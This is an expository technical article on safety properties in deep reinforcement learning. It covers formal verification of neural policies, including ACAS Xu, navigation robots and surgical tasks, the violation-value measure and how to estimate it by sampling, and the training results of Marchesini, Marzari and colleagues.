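# Learning safety properties during reinforcement learning, and states with more than one unsafe action

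## Policies, costs and safety properties

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Training produces a policy, a function that maps each state to an action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network with learned weights, so an engineer cannot tell from reading it what the agent will do in a situation that never came up in training.

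A safety property is a rule about one small part of that behaviour, of the form "in this region of states, do not take this action". This form is simple enough that a mathematical check can determine whether a given network obeys the rule. Experts who know the task normally write such rules before training starts. But when an agent learns by trial and error, each collision is evidence of an action that should have been forbidden. Since 2023, a few researchers have tried to derive the rules from that evidence.

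### A robot and its decision process

Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without a map. Its network has seven inputs. Five are distance readings from a lidar, a sensor that uses laser beams to measure how far away the nearest object is in a given direction; a reading near 0 means an obstacle is very close, and a reading of 1 means the way is clear to the end of the sensor's range. The other two inputs are the distance and the heading to the goal. The network has three outputs, one score each for going forward, turning left and turning right, and the robot carries out the action with the highest score. (The robot in their experiments was richer, with 21 readings and six actions.)

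The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by five ingredients:

- S, the set of states. For the robot, a state is one combination of the seven inputs.
- A, the set of actions: forward, left, right.
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before.
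- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A robot with five laser beams observes only part of the room's true state, but navigation papers mostly write s for the sensor readings and treat them as the full state.

The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected return of the policy π:

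J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over all random outcomes along the trajectory. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical reward for this kind of robot. At each step, the robot receives three times the decrease in its distance to the goal, minus 0.001 to discourage delay. It gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for a collision.

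### Two ways of using a cost

Many researchers prefer to keep harm separate from the reward, in a cost signal C(s, a) that is positive when an action has led to harm and zero otherwise. For the robot, harm means a collision, which happens on the same step as the wrong action. In other tasks, an action may do no immediate damage but make later damage unavoidable, and the cost signal then becomes positive only a few steps after the action.

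The simplest use of a cost is to subtract it. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, write the penalised objective as

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ·R(sₜ, aₜ) − Z ]

where Z is any penalty, for instance the cost itself. The difficulty is the size of Z. Some of their simulated obstacles let the robot pass straight through and merely registered a collision each time. With a small penalty, a short cut through such an obstacle pays. A very large penalty can produce a robot that keeps so far from everything that it never arrives.

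The alternative is to leave the reward alone and put a limit on the cost. If J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs under the policy, the constrained problem is

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

for some threshold d. The threshold is usually above zero, so the formulation tolerates some harm by design. For their constrained baseline, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli set it to 5 in a room with fixed obstacles and to 12 in a room with moving ones, simply matching the average cost of the penalty methods in the comparison.

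The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price on cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ·( J_C(π) − d )

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training as alternating between two steps. The first step improves the policy using the current penalty weight, λ. The second adjusts λ, which tends to rise while the policy's cost is over the limit and fall while it is under. A high final λ means that keeping the cost down takes away a lot of the policy's reward.

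The two formulations are closely related. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that, at any given moment, the policy in the constrained method is training on the reward R − λ·C. The term λ·C is a penalty on cost, and the algorithm adjusts its weight λ during training. With infinite data, this procedure converges to the best policy that keeps cost within the limit.

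Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that in practice the usual update makes λ oscillate and overshoot, so the agent breaks the constraint during training. They added damping terms from control engineering to reduce the oscillation, a problem that *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) still addresses. The permitted range of λ also matters. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested different caps on λ with agents that learn from stored data. On a simulated drone task, a cap of 2 left the average cost at more than 13 times the limit, while a cap of 5 reduced it to about a quarter of the limit. On tasks where the cost was already low, a high cap could reduce reward without any benefit.

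Marchesini and colleagues chose penalties over constraints, partly because a constraint narrows the set of policies the agent can explore. Their main criticism of both formulations is that a yes-or-no cost marks only one state and one action. It gives no information about neighbouring states, where the same action would probably also cause a collision, so the agent has to collide there too before it learns. This is awkward for a method meant to reduce collisions. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) again lists the lack of information about neighbouring states as a key limitation of current methods.

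### The form of a safety property

A safety property covers all the neighbouring states at once. Its precondition is a region of states, given as one interval for each input of the network. Its postcondition is a requirement on the network's output, typically that the policy must not select a particular action anywhere in that region.

For the robot, take the rule "there is an obstacle within 0.05 in front, so do not go forward". Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli get the 0.05 from the robot's top speed: as long as the obstacle is further away than that, the robot can avoid hitting it even at full speed. Written out in full, their precondition is:

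| Input | Meaning | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₀, x₄ | the outermost distance readings, one on each side | 0.95 to 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | the readings on either side of the front one | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| x₂ | the reading straight ahead | 0 to 0.05 |
| x₅, x₆ | distance and heading to the goal | −1 to 1 |

The postcondition is y₀ < y₁ and y₀ < y₂, where y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the scores for forward, left and right. This is slightly stronger than necessary, because one score higher than y₀ would be enough to keep the robot from going forward.

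The intervals −1 to 1 for the goal cover every value those inputs can take, so the rule applies wherever the goal is. The precondition also keeps the side readings, x₀ and x₄, close to 1, so it covers only states in which the robot faces something like a wall but has open space to its left and right. This makes it narrower than the English sentence. For example, a robot at the end of a tight corridor, with all five readings at 0.04, has an obstacle within 0.05 in front but is outside the region.

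Marchesini and colleagues wrote their own version for a robot with 11 distance readings, letting every reading except the front one vary over its full range, 0 to 1. That rule covers the corridor, but also many states in which going forward is only one of several unsafe actions.

### What formal verification decides

Given a network and a safety property, formal verification checks whether the network's output breaks the postcondition for any state in the region. If it does, the verifier returns such a state as a counterexample. If no such state exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many states in the region, which testing could not establish. In practice, the verifier may also reach a time limit before it finds an answer.

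Amir and colleagues showed how much testing can miss. They trained policies for a Turtlebot 3, a small research robot with seven lidar beams and the same three actions, and kept 780 that had reached a success rate of at least 96% during training. They then used a verifier to check each policy against three properties about a collision on the very next step, with the obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Of the 780 policies, 752 broke at least one property. A policy with a high success rate can still break a property because one bad state anywhere in the region is enough, however rarely the robot meets it. The violation value separately measures how much of the region is bad. A search that needs less computation, which follows the network's gradients towards bad inputs, found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that the verifier found. In tests on the physical robot,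 the policies the verifier had flagged did misbehave.

Each collision query covered only states in which the sensors showed that the robot could safely turn left or right, so none included a state in which every action was unsafe.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that the question is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the most common building block. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we fix which of those two cases applies to each unit, the whole network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods settle the question quickly. The question is difficult because n units allow 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The Turtlebot network had only 32 ReLUs, which give more than four billion combinations.

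NP-complete means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so making the policy shallower does not remove the difficulty.

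These are worst-case statements. The one-step collision queries on the Turtlebot usually finished within seconds, because good verifiers rule out most of the combinations without checking each one. Queries on larger networks can still take too long. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that a leading verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries about image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Checking a small finished policy is therefore quite practical, but repeating the check inside a training loop is not, as Marchesini and colleagues say of their own setting.

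Verification also has a limit that faster computers would not remove. A property of this kind covers one decision at a time, and the verifier has no information about where that decision leads. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini warn in their 2026 survey that a policy can behave well at every step and still end in harm, because small errors add up.

### The problem as stated in 2023

Marchesini and colleagues started with three hand-written properties: the robot must not go forward when an obstacle is close in front, turn left when one is close on the left, or turn right when one is close on the right. They expected the robot to face danger in situations these properties didn't cover, so whenever it collided, they immediately generated a new property. Its precondition was a fixed-size box around the state, and its postcondition ruled out the action the robot had just taken.

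They acknowledged that a rule made this way ignores "scenarios where multiple actions are unsafe for the same state". When the five-beam robot at the end of its corridor goes forward and hits the wall, training collects the property "not forward, here". Left and right may be just as bad, but the robot has tried neither, so the new property allows both. A policy that learns to respect this property may still collide by going left or right instead.

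Whether the turns are dangerous depends on the robot. Amir and colleagues' Turtlebot turned on the spot, so moving forward was the only action that could cause a collision. A robot that keeps rolling while it turns can hit something in any direction.

Marchesini and colleagues concluded from this that it was unclear how to collect and refine properties during training. They relied instead on task-level knowledge, which is what a designer knows about the task and the machine, such as the robot's size, its top speed and what each sensor reading means. They added that somebody typically has this knowledge in safety-critical work. That is probably true for a wheeled robot in a room, but less obviously so for a walking robot with many joints, for which Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli thought that writing the properties by hand could be infeasible.

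Their conclusion combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether properties collected during training can be good enough to replace hand-written ones. The second is what changes when a state has several unsafe actions, or when every available action is unsafe and prohibiting them all leaves the policy with no action to take. The third is how much task-level knowledge is still necessary, since a robot can learn from its collisions only if somebody has first defined what counts as a collision.

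## What a designer must know to write a safety property

To turn "there is an obstacle within 0.05 in front, so do not go forward" into intervals and a condition on the scores, a designer must know several unrelated things about the robot, its sensors and the room. Marchesini and colleagues call all of this task-level knowledge and treat it as a single assumption. But training might supply only some of it, so each part needs to be considered separately.

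### Six kinds of knowledge

The robot's forward rule depends on five kinds of knowledge. A rule that tells the robot what to do instead needs a sixth.

1. What counts as harm. Somebody has to decide which events make the cost signal positive. This is easy for the robot, because any contact with an obstacle counts. A surgical instrument has to touch tissue to do its job, so there the designer must say which contacts are harmful.

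2. Which inputs matter. The forward rule restricts the distance readings and leaves the goal inputs free, because a wall is equally solid wherever the goal is. Marchesini and colleagues tested what this choice is worth in training, by comparing properties that had the same small interval on every input with properties that covered all goal positions. Covering all goal positions gave better policies, although even the uniform intervals worked better than a plain penalty for collisions.

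3. How large the dangerous region is. The 0.05 in the forward rule depends on the robot's top speed, so a faster robot would need a larger number. So would the same robot with a shorter-range lidar, because the readings are fractions of the sensor's range.

4. Which action is to blame. If the robot drives forward into a wall, its last action caused the collision. But suppose it is going too fast to stop, turns left at the last moment and hits the wall with its right side. Turning left was the best action still available, and a rule against it would make things worse. The mistake was to keep going forward a few steps earlier.

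5. How the world responds to actions. Whether a turn is safe near a wall depends on whether the robot keeps rolling while it turns. Moving obstacles matter too: a distance that is enough for a wall may be too short for a person walking towards the robot.

6. Which action is a safe alternative. "Do not go forward" leaves the policy to choose between left and right. "Turn left" is a stronger rule, and whoever writes it must know that the left is clear.

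Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which the safe alternative matters. A drone has four distance readings, with x₀ to the right and x₁ to the left, and it can only turn right or left. At top speed, it needs 0.07 metres to avoid an obstacle by turning away. The rule is

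if x₀ ∈ [0, 0.07] and x₁, x₂, x₃ ∈ (0.07, 1], then y₀ < y₁

where y₀ and y₁ are the scores for right and left. With only two actions, forbidding right is the same as ordering left, so the precondition has to make sure that the left is clear. With three or more actions, a designer can forbid one without checking any of the others.

### Ten properties for aircraft

The best-known expert-written properties are for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Katz and colleagues used to test their verifier, Reluplex. The system's designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a decision process and computed the best advice for each situation in advance. The resulting table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks, totalling under 3 megabytes, to replace it.

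Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The others are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. Any collision caused by a bad advisory happens after the network gives it.

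Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The first four apply to most or all of the networks, and the other six each apply to only one.

| | Situation | Requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | holds for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| 2 | intruder distant and much slower | clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | holds for 1 network, fails for 35 |
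| 3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | not clear of conflict | holds for all 42 |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | not clear of conflict | holds for all 42 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right | holds |
| 6 | intruder sufficiently far away | clear of conflict | holds |
| 7 | large vertical separation | neither strong left nor strong right | timed out |
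| 8 | large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | clear of conflict or weak left | fails |
| 9 | intruder nearby, last advisory weak right | strong left | holds |
| 10 | intruder far away | clear of conflict | holds |

Properties 3 and 4 each forbid one action, like the robot's forward rule. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each specify the one acceptable action, so the designer had to know the safe alternative. Property 7 forbids two advisories, and property 8 forbids three by allowing only the other two.

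A verifier can check rules that forbid more than one action. To look for a violation of property 7, it can search for an input where strong left has the lowest score, and then for one where strong right does. In the corridor problem, a collected property forbids going forward but allows two equally bad turns. A property could forbid the turns as well, but someone would have to know that they are dangerous to write it.

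Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, but Katz and colleagues attribute this to the particular network and to the size of the region, which covers every angle and every distance up to 60,760 feet. Corsi and colleagues later reported a time of 65 seconds for the benchmark's seventh property, using a verifier that runs on a graphics card.

The expert rules were not always right. When 35 of 36 networks broke property 2, their behaviour was judged acceptable. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that was already turning might be advised to keep turning even when the intruder was far away. The failure on property 8 was a real error. It confirmed a disagreement with the original table already seen in simulation, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. In both cases, somebody had to judge whether the network or the rule was wrong.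 The ACAS Xu table provides a reference answer for that judgment, which the designer of a robot in a room would not have.

A network can also satisfy a correct property without preventing harm. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they meet in under a second, and even a strong turn would change the aircraft's heading by less than three degrees. If they are at the same height, no advisory is likely to help. Satisfying the property only shows that the network gives some warning.

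By the time Corsi and colleagues tested how much protection the whole standard list gives, it had grown to 15 properties. They estimated each model's collision rate by comparing its advice with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous encounters. A model that satisfied all 15 properties still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%.

They also tried a much shorter list: if an intruder is close on the left, never turn left, and the same for the right. Six models that had all earned the maximum reward broke these two rules to very different degrees:

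| Share of the two regions in which the model breaks the rule | Estimated collisions |
| --- | --- |
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

Two rules that need hardly any aviation expertise therefore predicted the collision estimate well, and the best model on them came close to the one that met all 15. Each level has only one model, so the gap between 0.56% and 0.72% may well be chance. The result is encouraging for designers who must write properties by hand to rank policies, but neither list was enough to rule out collisions.

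### Two surgical tasks

Colonoscopy, the inspection of the bowel with a camera, shows how much design can go into even a short list. Marzari's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, describes a simulated robotic capsule that steers itself through models of real patients' colons. Moving straight at the colon wall could eventually perforate it. The policy receives the camera image as a 4 × 4 grid of average brightness values, and at each step it steers up, down, left or right, or stops turning.

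A wall that is very close reflects a lot of light and looks bright. The designers used this to write four properties, one for each side of the image. Each property forbids steering toward its side when the cells there have a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the cells that show open space have a brightness between 0 and 0.6. The designers chose these thresholds themselves, and no property covers an image with a cell at 0.7, because that value is in neither interval.

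The coarse grid keeps the computation needed for verification manageable. It also makes the intervals meaningful, which they would not be on raw pixels. Marzari points out that small changes to an image's pixels produce a noisy picture rather than the view from a slightly different position. A box around a raw image would therefore mostly contain states that never occur.

The experiment compared a standard training algorithm with a constrained one that used a Lagrange multiplier to limit contact with the wall. A verifier then checked 300 policies from each method, selected because they reached the end of the colon with few collisions.

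| Bright side of the image | Standard policies that steer towards it | Constrained policies that steer towards it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| top | 300 | 221 |
| bottom | 246 | 198 |
| left | 80 | 53 |
| right | 167 | 161 |

Three of the constrained policies passed all four checks, and none of the standard ones did. For one standard policy, changing the brightness of a single cell by 0.18 determined whether it steered safely or towards the wall. Both methods had a perfect success rate on all the colon models, so a designer could not have identified the three good policies from the success rate alone.

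Marzari labels these three "completely safe", which is true only within the four regions. The properties don't specify where to steer instead. Marzari says this was deliberate, because naming an action would keep the policy from finding better strategies. Leaving the action out also meant the designers didn't need to know which way was safe at each bend.

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, studied a simulated operation in which a robot arm grasps the fat covering a kidney and lifts it to expose a tumour. They had to decide which contact counts as harm, and they included hitting the ribs or the spine but not touching soft tissue near the tumour. They then marked out a safe workspace and wrote 11 properties, each limiting movement in one direction while the arm either approached the tumour or lifted the fat. Each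 action moves the tip of the arm half a millimetre in a given direction, so a single wrong step at the boundary breaks the limit.

One policy received a penalty during training whenever it left the workspace or touched an organ. On average, it broke the properties in 3.07% of their regions, compared with 27.02% for a policy trained without the penalty, and it exposed the tumour about equally well. Most of the remaining violations involved one limit, on the side of the spine, which the policy still broke in 24.4% of the region. The policy therefore largely learned the limits it was given, but these results don't test whether those limits were the right ones, because the penalty and the properties describe the same workspace.

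Pore and colleagues also trained three policies on parts of the list. One of them trained on three properties, including the upper limit on sideways movement during the lift. It never broke that limit, but it broke the matching lower limit in 100% of the region, compared with 11.3% for the policy trained on no properties. A policy trained on three other properties broke the upper limit in another direction in 100% of the region, compared with 29.8% for the policy trained on none.

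On average, the three policies trained on only some of the properties were still safer than the one trained on none, with mean violations between 14.5% and 19.7%. Pore and colleagues suggest that a policy may compensate by moving away from one boundary and across another, but they leave the cause open. If they are right, the listed properties may push the policy towards a harm that the list omits, which can be worse than simply failing to prevent it.

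### How much a list leaves out

For each unsafe state that their wheeled robot ran into during training, Marchesini and colleagues counted how many of the hand-written properties had a region containing that state. The average was below one, so some unsafe states lay outside every region. More states may be uncovered than the average suggests, because a state where two regions overlap offsets one that no region covers.

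The forward rule can miss an unsafe state because it restricts only the central one of the 11 lidar readings. Suppose the robot is about to clip the corner of a box. The beam next to the central one might read 0.04 while the central beam passes the corner and reads 0.5. The rule then doesn't apply, even though going forward is unsafe.

The designer could extend the rule to more beams, but would then have to decide how many. If the rule includes beams that point too far to the side, the robot may be unable to drive along a wall or through a doorway. Corsi and colleagues similarly argue that forcing an agent to respect strict requirements can make the final policy worse.

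Marzari tried a list of 15 hand-written properties on the same kind of navigation task. Properties collected during training covered the unsafe states more fully and gave better policies than the list did. Marzari concludes that writing an exhaustive list by hand is infeasible for difficult environments. The experiment shows only that this list was not exhaustive, although its author knew the robot well and had every reason to write a good one.

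### Is the knowledge usually available?

Marchesini and colleagues defend hand-written properties on the grounds that somebody in safety-critical work typically has the knowledge to write them, and the examples so far mostly support this. ACAS Xu's designers had a model of how aircraft move. Pore and colleagues assumed that the surgeon knows the positions of the organs and the tumour from scans taken before the operation.

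Safety properties are even easier to write for industrial robot arms. Corsi and colleagues wrote two for each joint of a commercial arm. Each forbids rotating the joint further in a given direction when it is already at its limit in that direction, whatever the other joints are doing. The limits of the workspace determine the size of the region, and it is clear which action is unsafe.

The defence holds less well for machines with complicated dynamics. Marchesini and colleagues found properties hard to write for a simulated drone, so they used only automatic ones. Each property covered a box of size 0.05 around an unsafe state and banned actions close to the one the drone had just taken. They gave no measurement to justify this size, although they had given one for the wheeled robot.

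Marzari also used collected properties on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that must stay below a speed limit. Harm is easy to define here, but a designer who knew the limit would still have to know which combinations of posture and motor force take the runner over it, and whether the last push or an earlier one was responsible.

Power grids are a harder case for the defence, because they are safety-critical and their operators know a lot about them. Marzari uses a related method that restarts training from regions around earlier failures, which assumes that states close to a failure are also dangerous. For highly non-linear systems such as power grids, Marzari drops that assumption and stores the exact state. An engineer may understand such a grid very well but be unable to express that knowledge as one interval per input.

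## Measuring how much of a region breaks a property

A learning algorithm needs a number that falls as the policy gets safer. Formal verification gives only a yes or a no for each property, and a collision cost gives only a yes or a no for each step. The violation value is a finer measure:

violation value = (volume of the part of the region where the policy breaks the property) ÷ (volume of the whole region)

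*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) introduced a measure of how much of a region breaks a property, under the name "violation rate". The rate is 0 if the policy obeys the property everywhere in the region and 1 if the policy breaks it everywhere.

For example, a simplified forward rule might involve only the front reading and cover values from 0 to 0.05. If the policy stops going forward only when the reading falls below 0.04, it breaks the rule between 0.04 and 0.05, a fifth of the region, so its violation value is 0.2. If training moves the switching point to 0.045, the violation value falls to 0.1, while a yes-or-no cost stays the same.

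Marchesini and colleagues used the violation value as the penalty Z during training. Harm is immediate in their navigation tasks, so a property about a single decision suits them. Using the value this way is difficult because it changes with every update of the network, and the training algorithm uses it repeatedly.

### Why exact counting is slow

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, studied how to compute the value exactly. They round the inputs to a grid, so that the region contains a finite number of states, and count the states that break the property. Their algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any state in the region breaks the property and whether any state obeys it. If no state breaks it, the whole region is safe, and if no state obeys it, the whole region is unsafe. If the region contains both kinds of state, the algorithm cuts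 it in half and repeats the checks on each half. At the end it adds up the sizes of the unsafe pieces.

On a tiny network with two inputs, using a grid spacing of 0.01, the algorithm found that 8,951 of 10,201 states broke the property, a violation value of 87.7%. On networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, the algorithm took more than three hours. With five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. The algorithm has to keep cutting the pieces on the border between safe and unsafe states, and there are many more of these pieces when the network has more inputs.

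A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general, because the counting problem, called #DNN-Verification, is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions where any proposed solution is quick to check. The #P-complete problems are among the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" all at once. Katz and colleagues had already shown how to turn such a list into a network:

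- Each variable becomes an input that is 0 for false or 1 for true, and "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- Each clause becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − sum), where the sum runs over its three terms. This is 0 if all three are false and 1 if at least one is true.
- The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses, it equals n only if every clause is true.

If the output n counts as a violation, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. Counting violations therefore also counts satisfying assignments, a problem known to be #P-complete. The proof restricts each input to 0 or 1, and Marzari and colleagues use a grid to extend it to other ranges.

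This hardness applies to computing the exact count. If a formula has 50 variables and a single satisfying assignment, its network has a violation value of about one in a quadrillion. An estimate of zero is then almost exact, but it wrongly implies that no violation exists. A training penalty requires only an approximate value, which random sampling can provide with little computation.

### The sampling estimate

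Marchesini and colleagues compute the estimate in five steps:

1. Find the properties whose regions contain the robot's current state.
2. Draw m random states from each of those regions.
3. Run the network on the sampled states, and in each one subtract the forbidden action's score from every action's score.
4. Count the states in which the largest difference is 0 or less.
5. Divide this count by the total number of sampled states.

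The worked example uses one sampled state (m = 1), for which the network scores the three actions 3, 1 and 2. The first action, forward, is forbidden. Subtracting its score from all three gives 0, −2 and −1. The largest difference is 0, so no action scores higher than forward. The policy would therefore choose forward, and the state counts as a violation. Since this is the only sample, the estimate is 1.

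Suppose a second sampled state gives the scores 1, 3 and 2. The differences are now 0, 2 and 1. The largest is 2, so the policy would turn left and obey the property. The estimate falls to one half.

The robot doesn't have to move for any of this. The network is already in memory, and a modern graphics card can process thousands of sampled states at once. The method also avoids the second network that most constrained methods need to predict future costs. But when several actions are unsafe in the same state, step 5 dilutes the penalty, because it averages over properties that forbid different actions.

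### How many samples are enough

Let p be the true violation value and p̂ the share of violations among m states drawn independently and uniformly from the region. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, states that

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²)

Here ε is the error we are willing to accept. If the probability of a larger error should be at most δ, we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for m:

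m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01), the formula gives 1,060 samples. This number doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so sampling still works where exact counting fails.

Marzari and colleagues added probabilistic guarantees to the sampling method in their 2025 journal paper. The guarantee worked out for this method uses a different inequality, the Chernoff bound, and requires

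m ≥ 3·ln(2/δ) / ε²

This is the same formula with a constant six times as large, so it asks for 6,358 samples instead of 1,060. Both guarantees are valid, but Hoeffding's is tighter. At 99% confidence, they limit the error as follows:

| Samples | Largest error, Hoeffding | Largest error, Chernoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 16 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 5 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
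| 10,000 | 1.6 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

Plain sampling also compares well with a more elaborate method, CountingProVe, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues built for cases where exact counting is too slow. CountingProVe repeatedly splits the region and keeps one part at random, then counts exactly in the small piece that remains and scales the result up. On their test networks, it took between half an hour and five hours to produce intervals 3 to 5 percentage points wide at 99% confidence, using up to 1.5 million sampled violations for each split. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1.5 million uniform samples alone would put the estimate within 0.13 percentage points of the true value at the same confidence.

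Sampling works poorly when the violation value is very small. If 10,000 samples contain no violation, we can be 99% confident that the value is below 0.046%, but we can't conclude that it is zero. Marchesini and colleagues therefore sampled during training and ran a verifier on the finished policies.

### The accuracy test

To check the estimate, they took ten networks from random points in training and measured how much of each region broke the three hand-written properties for forward, left and right. They used both sampling and ProVe, an exact verifier.

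| Property | ProVe | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not forward | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.17% |
| not left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.65% |
| not right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.68% |
| mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.17% |
| time | about 157 seconds | about 0.053 seconds | about 0.060 seconds |

With 100 samples, the mean was off by 0.53 percentage points, or 0.69% of the exact value. With 10,000 samples, the error fell to 0.47% of the exact value, and sampling was still about 2,600 times as fast as ProVe.

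The 0.69% is an average over ten networks and three properties, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. During training, the robot receives one estimate at a time. With 100 samples and a true value near 76%, a single estimate is typically off by about 4 percentage points. Taking a hundred times as many samples takes only 13% longer, so there is little reason to accept an error that large.

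All the sampled means are also slightly below ProVe's figures, even with 10,000 samples. If the samples were drawn separately for each network, chance would typically produce gaps of about 0.14 percentage points, but the actual gaps are between 0.25 and 0.52. The verifier may be the cause. For example, if it stops splitting at some minimum size and counts the undecided pieces as unsafe, its values would be slightly too high. Whatever the cause, the difference is too small to matter for a penalty.

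### Results in training

The main experiments used the three hand-written properties plus one generated property for each collision. The simulated robot learned in a 4-by-4-metre room with fixed or moving obstacles, in episodes of at most 500 steps. Marchesini and colleagues compared four versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. One version had no safety signal, one subtracted a penalty from the reward for each collision, one subtracted the estimated violation value, and one used a Lagrange multiplier to keep the penalty under a limit. They trained each version ten times.

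They then ran the best policy from each run on a larger, unseen course with fixed and moving pass-through obstacles of different shapes. The last two columns of the table give verified violation values for the trained policies, averaged over the three hand-written properties.

| Training method | Goals reached, unseen course | Cost, unseen course | Violation value, fixed obstacles | Violation value, moving obstacles |
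| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no safety signal | 10.0 | 52.0 | 41% | 33% |
| cost penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 40% | 15% |
| violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 37% | 10% |
| constrained method | 2.5 | 18.2 | 39% | 12% |

The robot trained with the violation penalty reached more goals and had a lower cost than the one trained with the cost penalty. Its cost was practically the same as that of the robot trained with the constrained method (the gap of 0.3 was smaller than the spread between runs), but it reached three times as many goals. The constrained robot kept its cost low largely by doing little. The cost per goal was 2.3 with the violation penalty, 4.0 with the cost penalty, 5.2 without a safety signal and 7.3 with the constrained method.

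The verified values give weaker support for the violation penalty. With fixed obstacles, the four methods were within 4 percentage points of each other, and results for single properties varied by more than that between runs. With moving obstacles, all three safety signals helped a lot, and the violation penalty was only slightly ahead. On the forward rule alone, the constrained method was safer in both rooms. The evidence for the violation penalty therefore comes mainly from the unseen course, where harm was measured by collisions rather than by the quantity the penalty was designed to reduce.

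Except for the test on the simulated drone, these experiments also don't show how well generated properties work by themselves, because they always included the hand-written ones. The drone test used only generated properties, with the same settings as for the wheeled robot. Over ten runs, the violation penalty gave the best balance of reward and cost. The constrained method had trouble staying under its cost limit of 20 and did worse than both penalties. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and the experiment did not vary the size of the boxes around the unsafe states.

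### Volume is not probability

Policies that had learned to navigate still broke the rules in more than a third of the regions. This is probably partly because the violation value gives every state in a region equal weight, however rarely the state occurs.

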